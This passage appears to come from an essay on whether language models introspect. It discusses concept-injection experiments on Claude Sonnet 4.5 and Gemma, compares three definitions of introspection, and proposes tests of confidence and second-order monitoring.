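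Morris and Plunkett rate the detection of injected thoughts as the strongest test against causal bypassing. Steering towards a concept doesn't directly produce a "yes", so a bypass would need another route to that answer, such as a general bias towards saying yes. The experiments with unrelated questions and opposite vectors test for such routes.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small part of each concept vector mostly determined which concept the model named. The rest of the vector could possibly trigger a "yes" on its own, in which case the model would be reacting to a disturbance that accompanies the thought instead of to the thought itself. Researchers could test this by injecting each part separately and asking Lindsey's detection question.

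A test that excluded every bypass would still not answer Singh and colleagues' objection. The threshold rule doesn't bypass the activations, because its message depends entirely on their length. Ruling out a bypass establishes that the state causes the report, but not whether the system represents the state in producing it.

### Three cases and three definitions

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires only that a causal process connect an internal state to an accurate report of it. Unlike many traditional accounts, it does not require immediate knowledge of one's own mental states or privileged access to them. They point out that people might understand themselves with the same "theory of mind" they use to understand others. Under this definition, a model that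 notices something odd in its own output and correctly infers an injection could count as introspecting, although it fails Lindsey's requirement that the causal path stay internal.

*Privileged self-access matters for introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a system's self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. A report that is true and has the right cause therefore doesn't count if an outsider could be equally reliable with no more computation.

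The definitions differ on which of these cases count as introspection: the threshold rule, the gate circuit in Gemma, and a woman who has unknowingly taken a sedative and feels that something is wrong but can't say what.

| Case | Comsa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | Yes | Only if outsiders can't read the activations | No |
| Gate circuit | Yes, for a correct "yes" | Only if outsiders can't read the activations | Not established |
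| Person who feels that something is wrong | Yes | Usually | Probably |

Whether a mechanism counts as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition depends on what the third party can observe. Someone who sees only the text can't tell whether there was an injection, so the threshold rule and the gate circuit both have an advantage over that person. But someone who can read the activations can measure their norm with as little computation as the rule uses, and could probably train a simple classifier that detects injections more reliably than Gemma does. A model might then no longer count as introspective because researchers have better tools for inspecting it.

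The issue rarely arises for the woman, because nobody can easily read her brain state. She could still fail the test if a friend noticed her slurred speech before she felt anything. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, whether she is introspecting depends on whether a separate process represents her condition. That is plausible, because there is independent evidence that people have such processes, but her vague feeling alone doesn't prove it.

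The sedated woman can't identify the drug or say how her state has changed, yet most people would count her feeling as some awareness of her own condition. So a model's report isn't ruled out as introspection just because the model can't name the injected concept or trace its state to an injection. But the comparison doesn't establish that the model introspects, because people can report many other things about their minds, and an anomaly detector may give a model only one kind of report.

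The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people's judgments about their own memory often rely on shallow cues such as familiarity, rather than on direct access to the memory. Singh and colleagues cite his work as a warning that apparent self-knowledge can have a simple basis. But psychologists still study such judgments as metacognition, so a model's reliance on a simple cue doesn't settle whether it is monitoring itself.

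### Evidence for a separate second-order process

Singh and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that human self-monitoring is distinct from the processes it monitors. Two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence tracks whether they are right. Disrupting certain prefrontal areas can impair confidence judgments without affecting performance. The two processes also fail in different ways. An error in the task produces a wrong answer, while an error in monitoring can make someone doubt a correct answer or trust a wrong one.

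They conclude that no purely behavioural test can establish strong introspection in a language model. That may be too strict, since the evidence about people's confidence is also behavioural. Still, behaviour alone seldom rules out a simpler mechanism, and researchers can intervene on a model far more precisely than on a brain.

Researchers could test confidence by asking a model whether it detects an injection and how sure it is. If two models detected injections equally well, but only one was more confident when it was right, that model would seem to know more about its own performance. But a strong injection can both make the correct answer easier and raise confidence, without any second-order process. Researchers would therefore need to compare answers at the same injection strength and check whether confidence tracks accuracy more closely than the strength of the detection signal can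 explain.

Interventions would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could look for a component whose removal eliminates reports of an injection while the injected concept still influences the model's other behaviour, and for another whose removal eliminates that influence but not the reports. Restoring Gemma's gate features reduced detection much more than naming, which is a partial separation of this kind.

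Separation between a model's report and its behaviour is not enough to show a second-order representation, because a simple alarm can also be separate from the rest of a system. In fine-tuned models, reporting a vector did not help the model resist its influence, as one would also expect if the report came from an alarm that nothing else in the model uses. Evidence for a second-order representation should therefore include signs that the model can use the same signal in different ways.

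Reversing the question would test this. In a run without an injection, researchers could set Gemma's gate features to the activity they have during an injection, then ask, "Was this a normal run, with no injection?" Low gate activity weakens "No", so if the gates are a simple switch, the change would push the model towards "Yes". If they represent an abnormal state, it should push the model towards "No", even though the same signal produces "Yes" when the question is whether there was an injection. *Introspection or entropy* asked smaller models a similar reversed question and got mixed results, but it did not intervene on particular components.

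If Gemma's gates are simple switches, researchers could repeat the test with earlier components, such as those behind the apparent surprise at layer 45. They could also ask the model to rate its confidence in an unrelated calculation, or to say which of two earlier passages it had processed abnormally. If the same signal produced the right answer to each question, the model would be using information about its own state, and a fixed link between irregularity and "yes" would no longer explain its reports.
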